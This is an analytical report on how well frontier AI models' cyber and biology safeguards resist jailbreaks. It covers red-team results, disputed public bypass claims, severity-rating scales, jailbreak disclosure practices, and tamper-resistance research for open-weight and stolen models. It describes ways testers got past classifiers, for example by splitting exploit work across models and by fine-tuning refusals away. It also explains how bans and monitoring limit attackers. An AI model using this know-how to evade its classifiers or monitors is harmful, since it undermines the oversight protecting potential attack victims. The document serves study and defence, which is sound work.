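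Anthropic could still truthfully report that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, because its launch report used the term only for techniques that unblock most or all cyber tasks, and many of the report's tasks required long sequences of actions. The company had also focused the classifiers' training on such tasks because they make large-scale abuse possible. Fable 5 was therefore better protected against someone who wanted it to run a whole attack than against someone who wanted advice on one step. Anyone who knew only about the thousand hours would have thought the safeguards stronger than the full report suggested.

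Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The evidence roughly supports this for complete attacks. UK AISI had not achieved one after about two days, and Trajectory Labs needed five days to make an existing technique work against the launch version. For single questions, the safeguards lasted a few hours. UK AISI warned against using its times to rank Fable 5 against other models, because it had a short testing window and had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

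Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before the launch. Such investment seems to matter more than the model's capability. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a UK AISI researcher, reported that testers had broken every system they tried, but that the time they needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. A model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

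### Universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's models

In April 2026, two months before Fable 5's release, UK AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

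OpenAI reports that before releasing GPT-5.6 in the summer, it spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on a standard AI chip, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks and seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

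For its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI worked on the model's own refusals as well as the classifiers around it. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its collection of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but at that rate, refusals alone would still have a 59% chance of letting through at least one of ten independent attempts, so OpenAI still depends on its classifiers and on monitoring.

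### Public claims about Fable 5

Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator said he had bypassed its safeguards and obtained harmful material on cybersecurity and chemistry. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, he also published what he described as the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any conversation. Anthropic did not confirm that the prompt was genuine. Even a genuine prompt would prove little about the safeguards, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts itself and doesn't treat their disclosure as a cybersecurity risk.

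According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined the examples and said that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content. Anthropic is well placed to know which model wrote an answer because it has the logs, but outsiders have to trust its account. The review of recent use is weaker evidence, since a bypass that evades the company's detectors once may evade them again when staff search the records.

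Anthropic's reply was also compatible with Pliny being partly right. The company stressed that the classifiers are separate from the model and keep working when someone overcomes the model's refusals. Pliny could therefore have defeated the refusal training without obtaining anything the classifiers are meant to stop. He may have found a real but minor bypass, but the public evidence doesn't establish a serious one.

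The security firm 0DIN pays researchers for jailbreaks and runs its whole collection against each new model. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that 130 of the collected jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew before the firm had finished testing. 0DIN sells a scanner for this kind of testing, so it has a commercial reason to stress that every model still has weaknesses. But Hall also called 11 a low number and gave Anthropic credit for it.

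The counts are good evidence that known techniques still worked on Fable 5, and that fewer worked than on earlier models. They can't be turned into success rates because Hall doesn't say how many jailbreaks were in the collection. He also doesn't explain what each jailbreak unblocked, so the 11 might include techniques for obtaining material unrelated to cyberattacks. That could explain why Fable 5 complied with no harmful cyber requests when a partner of Anthropic's tried 30 public jailbreaks on it. The shortened test may also account for some of the fall from 91 to 11. Developers can train their safeguards on published techniques, so a model can do well against an old collection and still be vulnerable to a new technique.

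Hall attributes the government's order to Pliny's announcement, but Anthropic and most press reports attribute it to the Amazon researchers' report of a different bypass.

### Results since Fable 5's return

On June 30, the day before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic repeated that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for it. In its September report on Fable 5.1, the company wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for that model, and that the same was still true of Fable 5. The September claim is weaker than the June one because Anthropic defines a critical jailbreak as one that is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack. A universal jailbreak that took experts weeks to find might not qualify.

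Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible bypasses. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that in one, the model had only found and repaired a flaw, which Anthropic's rules allow. In the other ten, the testers had obtained answers that were each permitted. Four of these ten sessions ended with a working exploit, after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps.

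Anthropic did not regard this as a failure of the safeguards, because every answer was within its policy. It also expected that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5's help, but it reported no test of this. A working exploit is about as useful to an attacker whichever model wrote the last part. This outcome is to be expected if requests often leave out their purpose, because classifiers that work as designed can then let through answers that contribute to an attack.

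The other testers got less. 10a Labs tried over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan, which also runs Anthropic's bounty, used an automated attacker to ask the model 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. For harmful questions, this puts the upper limit on the attacker's success rate at about 3% with 95% confidence, if the questions are a fair sample of what attackers would ask and their outcomes are independent. That limit is much weaker than the one from 198,000 attempts, though Gray Swan's questions were more varied than the eight that Anthropic used in January. In Anthropic's own automated tests, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

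Anthropic considers Fable 5.2's safeguards as strong as before, although they blocked far fewer requests in early tests. Both can be true if the classifiers have become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. The fall in blocked requests measures only how much less the safeguards interfere with users. To confirm that the safeguards are as strong as before, testers would have to attack both versions with the same methods and effort.

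Resistance to jailbreaks can also decline in newer models. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for its latest models on November 17, 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI found both models less resistant to jailbreaks, though changes to which high-risk requests they refuse partly made up for the decline. OpenAI also placed both models in its highest category for cyber ability, so bypassing their safeguards could do more harm than bypassing those of their predecessors. A good test result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, even from the same company.

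The most recent report from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 1, 2026), describes how both models successfully attacked a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. UK AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards for the test, so it measured the attack capabilities that the safeguards need to block, but not how well they block them.

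### Bans, monitoring and the real attacker

Testers and criminals work under different conditions. In an earlier project on biological weapons, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without some of their guardrails, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some safeguards and enforcement so that the testers could examine one part at a time. Inside knowledge and freedom from bans make a bypass quicker to find, so a criminal with neither would probably need longer than UK AISI did. But a criminal group can keep trying for months, while UK AISI had only days with Fable 5 before the launch.

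Bans make attacks harder by limiting how many attempts each account can make. Suppose again that a safeguard stops 99% of independent attempts, and that the company closes an account after ten blocked requests. Each account then has a 9.6% chance of succeeding before it is closed, so an attacker who wants a 95% chance overall needs about 30 accounts instead of one. Opening that many is a minor nuisance if an account requires only an email address, but a serious obstacle if it requires a verified identity.

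The company can't ban people the first time its classifiers block them, because the classifiers also block harmless requests. Someone who triggers them in 4% of sessions has a 56% chance of doing so at least once in 20 sessions, and many of those people would be programmers doing ordinary work. OpenAI uses a milder measure. It says it trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its behaviour for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. If repeated failures get an attacker flagged, each failure makes the next attempt less likely to succeed, which offsets some of what the attacker learns.

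Monitoring helps most against attacks that need many steps. If an attack takes ten requests and the company has an independent 10% chance of noticing each one, the company will notice at least one 65% of the time. But a bypass that hides one request from the monitors may also hide the other nine, and then the chance stays close to 10%. Bounties and laboratory tests rarely measure the chance of detection, because their participants have permission to attack and no reason to avoid being noticed.

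A successful test puts an upper limit on the effort a bypass requires, such as the six hours UK AISI's experts needed for GPT-5.5. If testers fail, the result gives only a rough idea of the least effort that people with similar skills, access and tools might need. Such estimates go out of date. In February 2026, a month after Anthropic reported its 1,736 hours, UK AISI developed an automated method that CNAS calls the strongest yet for finding jailbreaks. Trajectory Labs later spent about five days applying it to Fable 5's safeguards on Opus 4.8. It found no universal jailbreak but got some answers to single questions. None of the testers in the January trial had this method, so the trial can't show how its safeguards would have fared against it.

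## Judging bypasses by cost and severity

A developer that cannot rule out bypasses can still try to make them narrow, hard to find and short-lived, and save its strongest responses for the few that could do serious damage. Success is a matter of degree, so someone has to measure how hard a bypass is to find and how much it helps an attacker.

### The cost of finding a bypass

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as cybersecurity or biological weapons. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, built software to combine more than 60 published jailbreak techniques and ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models. The software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and experts guided the other 500. Finding a universal jailbreak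 cost about $58 on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI puts the cost for those two above $14,200.

That price is for an attacker who combines known techniques. UK AISI's experts found some universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 within hours. A gang that expects a large ransom could also afford $14,200. The figure mainly shows that Fable 5's safeguards, unlike Grok 4.5's, keep out people with little money or patience.

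Attackers can also take a refused request to another company's model, which is why FAR.AI subtitled *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". Strong safeguards on Fable 5 prevent only the harm that people can't do with a less protected model.

Defence in depth makes bypasses hardest when the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose a model's refusal training stops 90% of harmful requests and its classifiers stop 99%. If the two fail independently, one harmful request in a thousand gets through. If every disguise that gets past the classifiers also gets past the refusal training, one in a hundred gets through and the refusal training adds no protection. Safeguards that analyse the same text probably miss some of the same requests. A check on who holds the account doesn't depend on the wording of a request, so it may add more protection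 than another filter.

Layers that act after the model has answered limit how long an attacker can use a bypass. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) describes a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, before it released Fable 5. Attackers used about two thirds of the accounts to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 6.5% to move through networks they had already broken into. The study leaves out attackers Anthropic didn't detect, so it doesn't show how well the monitoring works.

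### The price of a wider safety margin

A safety margin is a range of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. It also helps protect against jailbreaks, because a minor jailbreak unblocks only requests in the margin. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor.

Harmful requests are so rare that even an accurate classifier can block mostly harmless requests from ordinary users. Suppose a million requests include 100 harmful ones. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

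Now suppose the company widens the margin. The classifier catches 99.5% of the harmful requests but wrongly blocks 4% of the rest, or 39,996 requests. The company stops an average of 0.5 more harmful requests per million and blocks 29,997 more harmless ones, or about 60,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. If every false alarm costs a user ten cents' worth of time and quality, stopping one more harmful request costs about $6,000. That would be a low price if the request could help someone make a biological weapon, but far too expensive if it concerned a software flaw that any free scanner can find. The width of the margin should therefore depend on the subject.

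A company can avoid part of this trade-off by improving the classifier instead of moving its threshold. Dark Reading's *'Constitutional Classifiers' Technique Mitigates GenAI Jailbreaks* reports that in Anthropic's tests in early 2025, classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks against a version of Claude from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals rose by less than one percentage point. Fable 5 launched with far more false alarms, especially in biology. In an informal test, seconds0 gave it 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. The classifiers blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Oddly, school biology fared worse than virology, though with 15 questions in each subject the difference could be chance.

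Security professionals complained too. While writing the newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Resilient Cyber asked Fable 5 for recent literature on scoring jailbreaks, and the classifiers handed the request to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. Dangerous and useful work can look alike in this field. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic said in August that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, described the harmless uses in detail with the help of experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Users could now ask about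 laboratory results and symptoms, but the classifier still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

A few more weeks of work could therefore have prevented many of the launch version's false alarms. It is less clear whether the narrower classifier misses more harmful requests. Anthropic checked that it still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research, but did not publish a rate.

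### The draft severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), the common scale it was developing with Amazon and other companies. The scale rates a jailbreak on four axes, two for what an attacker gains and two for how soon the jailbreak could lead to a real attack.

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available | Scanners, public attack software or other models do as well | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
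| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

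Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak can be hard to operate and still help an expert hacker a great deal. Poor answers reduce the capability gain. If most of the vulnerabilities a model reports are false, an attacker needs expertise to pick out the real ones.

Anthropic adds the four scores, and the total determines a level: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Expected harm is roughly the damage multiplied by the chance that it happens, so adding the scores makes sense if each step on an axis multiplies the underlying quantity, as on a logarithmic scale. But a zero on one axis doesn't make the total zero, as it would in multiplication, so the scale needs a separate rule that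 if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples for the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. An example of SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, is CJS-0 if it comes from common tutorials.

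Anthropic may raise the calculated level if the formula understates the danger, but may not lower it. It gives three possible reasons for raising it: one output is severe enough by itself, no fix will be available soon, or the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with others. The first could apply to a technique that works only once but reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. Such a technique would score zero for breadth, so its total could be misleadingly low.

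Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to log their activity. The flaw became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding it then, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe, because the attacker would have gained a way into many systems that nobody knew they had to repair. A jailbreak that gets a model to do the same thing today is rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw and the capability gain is therefore zero.

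### Scoring the Amazon finding

By Anthropic's account, the bypass that led to the June order is CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same things and the capability gain is therefore zero. The rating holds even though the technique was easy to use and the press had published the gist of it.

The administration never scored the bypass, but its description would put it at or near CJS-4, the top of the scale. If the technique unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos, the capability gain and breadth were both very high. If it produced something like a working cyber weapon, as David Sacks said, it was also easy to turn into an attack. And if five other companies found it within days of the launch, attackers could probably find it too.

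Anthropic's comparison did not rule out a case between these two, in which the technique also worked on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. The capability gain would then be high even if the technique only found flaws, and Anthropic says it does not want attackers to have a jailbreak that reliably does this. The level would probably be medium or high.

Officials could not have used the scale to determine whose account was right, but it shows what they needed to find out. The two accounts differ most on capability gain. With the technique and suitably difficult code, CAISI might have compared Fable 5 with other models in a few days. That comparison would have been more useful than the calls on June 12.

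### A successor from the industry

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit supported by the AI industry, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the Forum's framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the framework.

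The Forum also uses four axes, each scored from zero to three, and defines the scores more concretely. A capability gain of three means the jailbroken model can attack about as well as a model without safeguards. Breadth, which the Forum calls capability scope, is three if the technique works on at least two unrelated kinds of cyber task without a redesign. Ease of deployment is three if a novice can start an automated attack with little effort. Ease of discovery is zero if the search requires a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure.

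The Forum's main change is to how the scores combine. Under Anthropic's draft, a trick that helps attackers only slightly but is public and effortless could get the same total as a secret technique that helps them enormously. The Forum uses capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so they can compensate for it less. This is an improvement because a useless trick isn't dangerous, even if it is widely known.

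The administration's claim about the June bypass almost exactly matches the Forum's definition of a capability gain of three, while on Anthropic's account the gain would still be zero. The Forum says a jailbreak with a score of zero may still be harmful and that developers should handle it through their ordinary policies.

The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, the framework is meant to give developers a common way to measure the severity of bypasses and to identify those that need attention. Anthropic has already used the top level of its own scale as a reference point in its September report on Fable 5.1. No government is known to have used either scale to decide how to respond to a bypass.

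### From a score to a response

For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start putting preliminary fixes in place as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Its example of such a jailbreak is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. But none of the four axes measures whether an attack is under way, so someone would have to use judgement to account for that.

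CNAS had proposed its own axes on June 26, before either industry draft appeared. It wanted the government to do the rating.

| Question | Anthropic | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| For how many tasks does it work? | Breadth | Universality | Capability scope |
| How hard is it to use? | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis | Ease of deployment |
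| How easily can others obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery |
| Does it work in long tasks? | No separate axis | Depth | No separate axis |
| How do the ratings combine? | A sum that sets a minimum level | No formula | A sum limited by capability gain |

The most useful axis CNAS adds is depth, which distinguishes bypasses that work for a single exchange, for a conversation of several turns, and for long tasks in which the model acts by itself. UK AISI's bypass of Fable 5 was reliable only for single questions, so on this axis it would be a serious but limited finding. The industry scales would have to fit it under breadth or ease of use. CNAS's "unlocks" axis also covers how dangerous the content is and whether an attacker could already get it elsewhere.

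CNAS's larger proposal is for CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process. They would receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, try it on other companies' models, and assess its severity. They would also share the findings within the government and decide when publication was safe. Every month they would meet with developers to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

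The response would then depend on the assessment. For a mild jailbreak, a patch might be enough. For more serious ones, the government could seek broader fixes to the safeguards, restrict the model to users with verified identities, or cut off public access. It could also help likely targets, such as hospitals or power companies, strengthen their defences. In June the government went almost directly to cutting off access, before anyone had publicly reproduced the bypass or its variants.

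CNAS's process would have taken some time, and an official who believed that attackers were already using the bypass might have refused to wait. But an agency could restrict a model for a few days while it ran the tests, with the restriction ending automatically unless the tests confirmed the danger. CNAS doesn't propose such a time limit, though it would have suited the June order, which had no end date.

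### Objections to scoring

Under both industry scales, a bypass becomes less severe when rival models improve, even if it works as well as before. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, wrote complete exploits for Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 runs. Mythos did so in 56. On a more demanding kind of exploit, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%. If GLM-5.3 counts as an available tool, a jailbreak that makes Fable 5 write such exploits now helps attackers much less than it would have in June.

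The falling score is correct for deciding whether to take Fable 5 offline, because attackers would still have GLM-5.3, but it is misleading as a measure of whether the world is becoming safer. For that, governments would need a separate measure of what attackers can do with all available tools. They should also record the date and the comparison models beside every score.

Another objection is about who does the scoring. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes the draft as part of a bid to set rules for the whole industry. Resilient Cyber argues that companies will lack credibility if they own the scale used to evaluate their models, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards. The author has an interest too, as a founding member of an OWASP project with a competing scale. But the problem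 he describes is real, because a company that reports no critical jailbreaks may have scored serious ones too leniently.

Developers know their models best and hold the logs, so a good scale would be hard to write without them. The greater risk is letting them apply it alone. The rule against lowering a level helps little if the company chose the initial scores. Outsiders could check those scores if the company published its reasons, or if CAISI repeated the tests. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies are instead planning their own standards body without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027.

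Resilient Cyber also draws a lesson from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and served as a model for the jailbreak scales. For years, US agencies set repair deadlines largely by CVSS scores. The article cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The scores did not show whether attackers were using a flaw or whether the affected computer was reachable from the internet. The federal government has since switched to an approach that considers such circumstances.

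The jailbreak scales also don't account for the setting in which a model is used. A bypass is more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot, even if the prompt is identical. The developer of a model like Fable 5, which the public uses for many purposes, can't name a single setting. It could at least state the worst plausible one and let customers adjust the score for their own systems.

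The last difficulty is that a single severe output can matter more than a technique's average performance. A jailbreak that fails 99 times still does serious damage if it then reveals another Log4Shell. Anthropic's floor rule allows for this, but a level that depends on discretion is harder to predict, and predictability was part of the reason for having a scale. Anthropic has not specified who would make the judgement. If the company and the government could each raise a level on their own, they might repeat the June dispute, this time over which level applies.

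### Where to report a jailbreak

Nobody can score a jailbreak they haven't heard of, and researchers often have nowhere to report one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from any security-flaw reporting programmes they had. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

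For biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, both OpenAI and Anthropic require researchers to join a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless the company expressly consents to disclosure. A researcher who finds that one technique works on several companies' models may therefore be unable to warn the other companies. Some researchers refuse to sign, and publish their jailbreaks on social media instead. This makes the jailbreaks more dangerous, since a public technique gets the highest score for discoverability, while a confidential one can get the lowest.

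One reason for secrecy is that criminals could use a published jailbreak before the developer fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but argue that a temporary embargo would be enough, as it usually is for software flaws. Google says it has no such programme because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. That may be true of jailbreaks in general, but Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a classifier against the technique in Amazon's report. Developers may also fear that a record of known weaknesses would help people sue them.

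The channel that Anthropic opened for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the June order is much better. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish the findings after agreeing on the timing, and tell other affected companies. But it offers no payment and does not cover biological or chemical weapons, where a missed report could lead to the most deaths.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take over. It would accept reports all year, grade them by one published standard, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After the embargo, it would pay and credit the finder and publish how long each company took to make repairs. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a professional stake in outside testing. But the proposal closely follows an arrangement that has worked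 for ordinary software since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began taking reports of flaws and coordinating repairs among companies. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the same process, though developers are free to ignore them.

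## Models whose weights are public or stolen

A jailbreak report is useful only if the developer can still fix the model. The demand for safeguards that "cannot be removed" is most literal when the weights are public or stolen, because anyone with a copy can run the model without its classifiers and train it to stop refusing.

According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, improve the safeguards, choose who uses the model or withdraw it. The developer therefore cannot give an absolute guarantee. It also cannot promise to repair known bypasses, because each holder decides whether to install a repaired version. Publication also has benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient data to anyone, and researchers can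 study the model's internal workings.

Retraining can also remove the safeguards of hosted models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, through the service that let OpenAI's customers adapt it. That is a good reason to supervise such services. But OpenAI could inspect the customers' training data, filter the adapted model's answers or close the service, none of which the publisher of an open-weight model can do.

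### Safeguards that survive retraining

A safeguard is tamper-resistant if it still works after someone has altered the model's weights. Ordinary refusal training is not tamper-resistant, because it can fail after a handful of training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights based on a batch of examples.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build in resistance by rehearsing the attack. Their method, TAR, starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. In each round, simulated attackers retrain copies of the model, and TAR then adjusts the original weights so that later attackers will recover less of the dangerous ability. It looks for the weights θ that minimise

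λ₁ × average of H(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × U(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the model after an attacker has retrained it, H is a penalty for the dangerous ability that this model has recovered, U is a penalty for general ability that the original model has lost, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two penalties. Without U, the best solution would be to fill the model with random numbers. TAR uses mathematics similar to what researchers had already used to find weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly, but it searches for weights from which the model learns dangerous tasks slowly.

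The results depended heavily on the choice of objective, H. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximized the attacker's errors, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. They got better results by maximizing the attacked model's uncertainty about each next word, which eventually impeded the simulated attacker at every step.

The researchers then tried up to 26 attacks, many of them not used in training, and reported that the safeguards resisted hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. They measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, as a proxy for the hazardous material itself. TAR resisted the attacks far better than 12 earlier safeguards at a similar level of general ability. The researchers did not test jailbreak prompts, and they assumed an attacker with limited computing power, since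 someone who could pay for a large part of the original training could build an unprotected model instead.

Later in 2024, Qi and colleagues retested TAR and a related defence and found that modest changes to the attacker's training could undo the protection. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) extended the criticism to attacks that involve no retraining. The number of training steps a defence withstands is therefore weak evidence of its strength unless the attacker also varied the kind of attack. Researchers had chosen such different attacks and measures that their defences were hard to compare, so *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering.

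A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights, where an attacker only has to uncover it. If the developer removes the relevant texts before training, the attacker has to supply the knowledge and teach it to the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word pieces) of text about biological threats, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

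However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or a search tool retrieved, because filtering removes knowledge from a model but not its ability to reason about what it reads. Filtering therefore protects best where the dangerous facts are hard to find, and does little to stop someone who already has the right documents.

Ten thousand steps is also less work than it sounds. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that even attacks of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A rough calculation supports that cost for a model as small as O'Brien's. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the longest attack needed about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, which one leading AI chip could do in several hours. A criminal group could afford many times that.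 The filtered models survived a cheap attack that would have defeated almost any other defence, but the experiment can't show whether they would survive an expensive one.

According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), current safeguards typically fail across the range of changes that someone with the weights can make. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes methods for erasing dangerous knowledge from a trained model as promising but early-stage.

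Cybersecurity is harder to filter than biology, because many of the skills a model needs to repair code also help it break code. Moonshot AI tried in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by November 4. It removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice tasks but kept general programming. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The filtered model thus failed about twice as often, but it still succeeded on most tasks and beat its predecessor. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That aim is relative to what other models can do, and it is much more realistic than promising that the model cannot help attackers.

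Before publishing weights, a developer can at least test how dangerous the model becomes when retrained for harmful tasks. OpenAI did this in 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss and judged that even the retrained version stayed below its threshold for high risk. *Open Technical Problems* identified no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. The developer assumes that someone will remove the model's refusals, so they play no part in the decision to release it. The test can still underestimate the risk if someone finds a better retraining method after the weights are public.

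### Stolen weights

If a hosted model's weights are stolen, anyone with a copy can use it as an open-weight model. A guarantee about Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have to cover Anthropic's staff, its computers and those of its cloud partners, as well as the classifiers. If thieves had a 2% chance of taking the weights in any year, the guarantee would have at least a 2% chance of failing that year, even if no prompt could get past the safeguards.

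*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, describes 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and steal its weights, from bribing employees to compromising the hardware supply chain. It also defines five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop most operations by the most capable states. RAND judged that nobody could reach the highest level at the time, and that getting there would take years and help from governments. A developer can make theft harder by limiting who can access the weights and how much data can leave its systems, but each measure also slows down its researchers.

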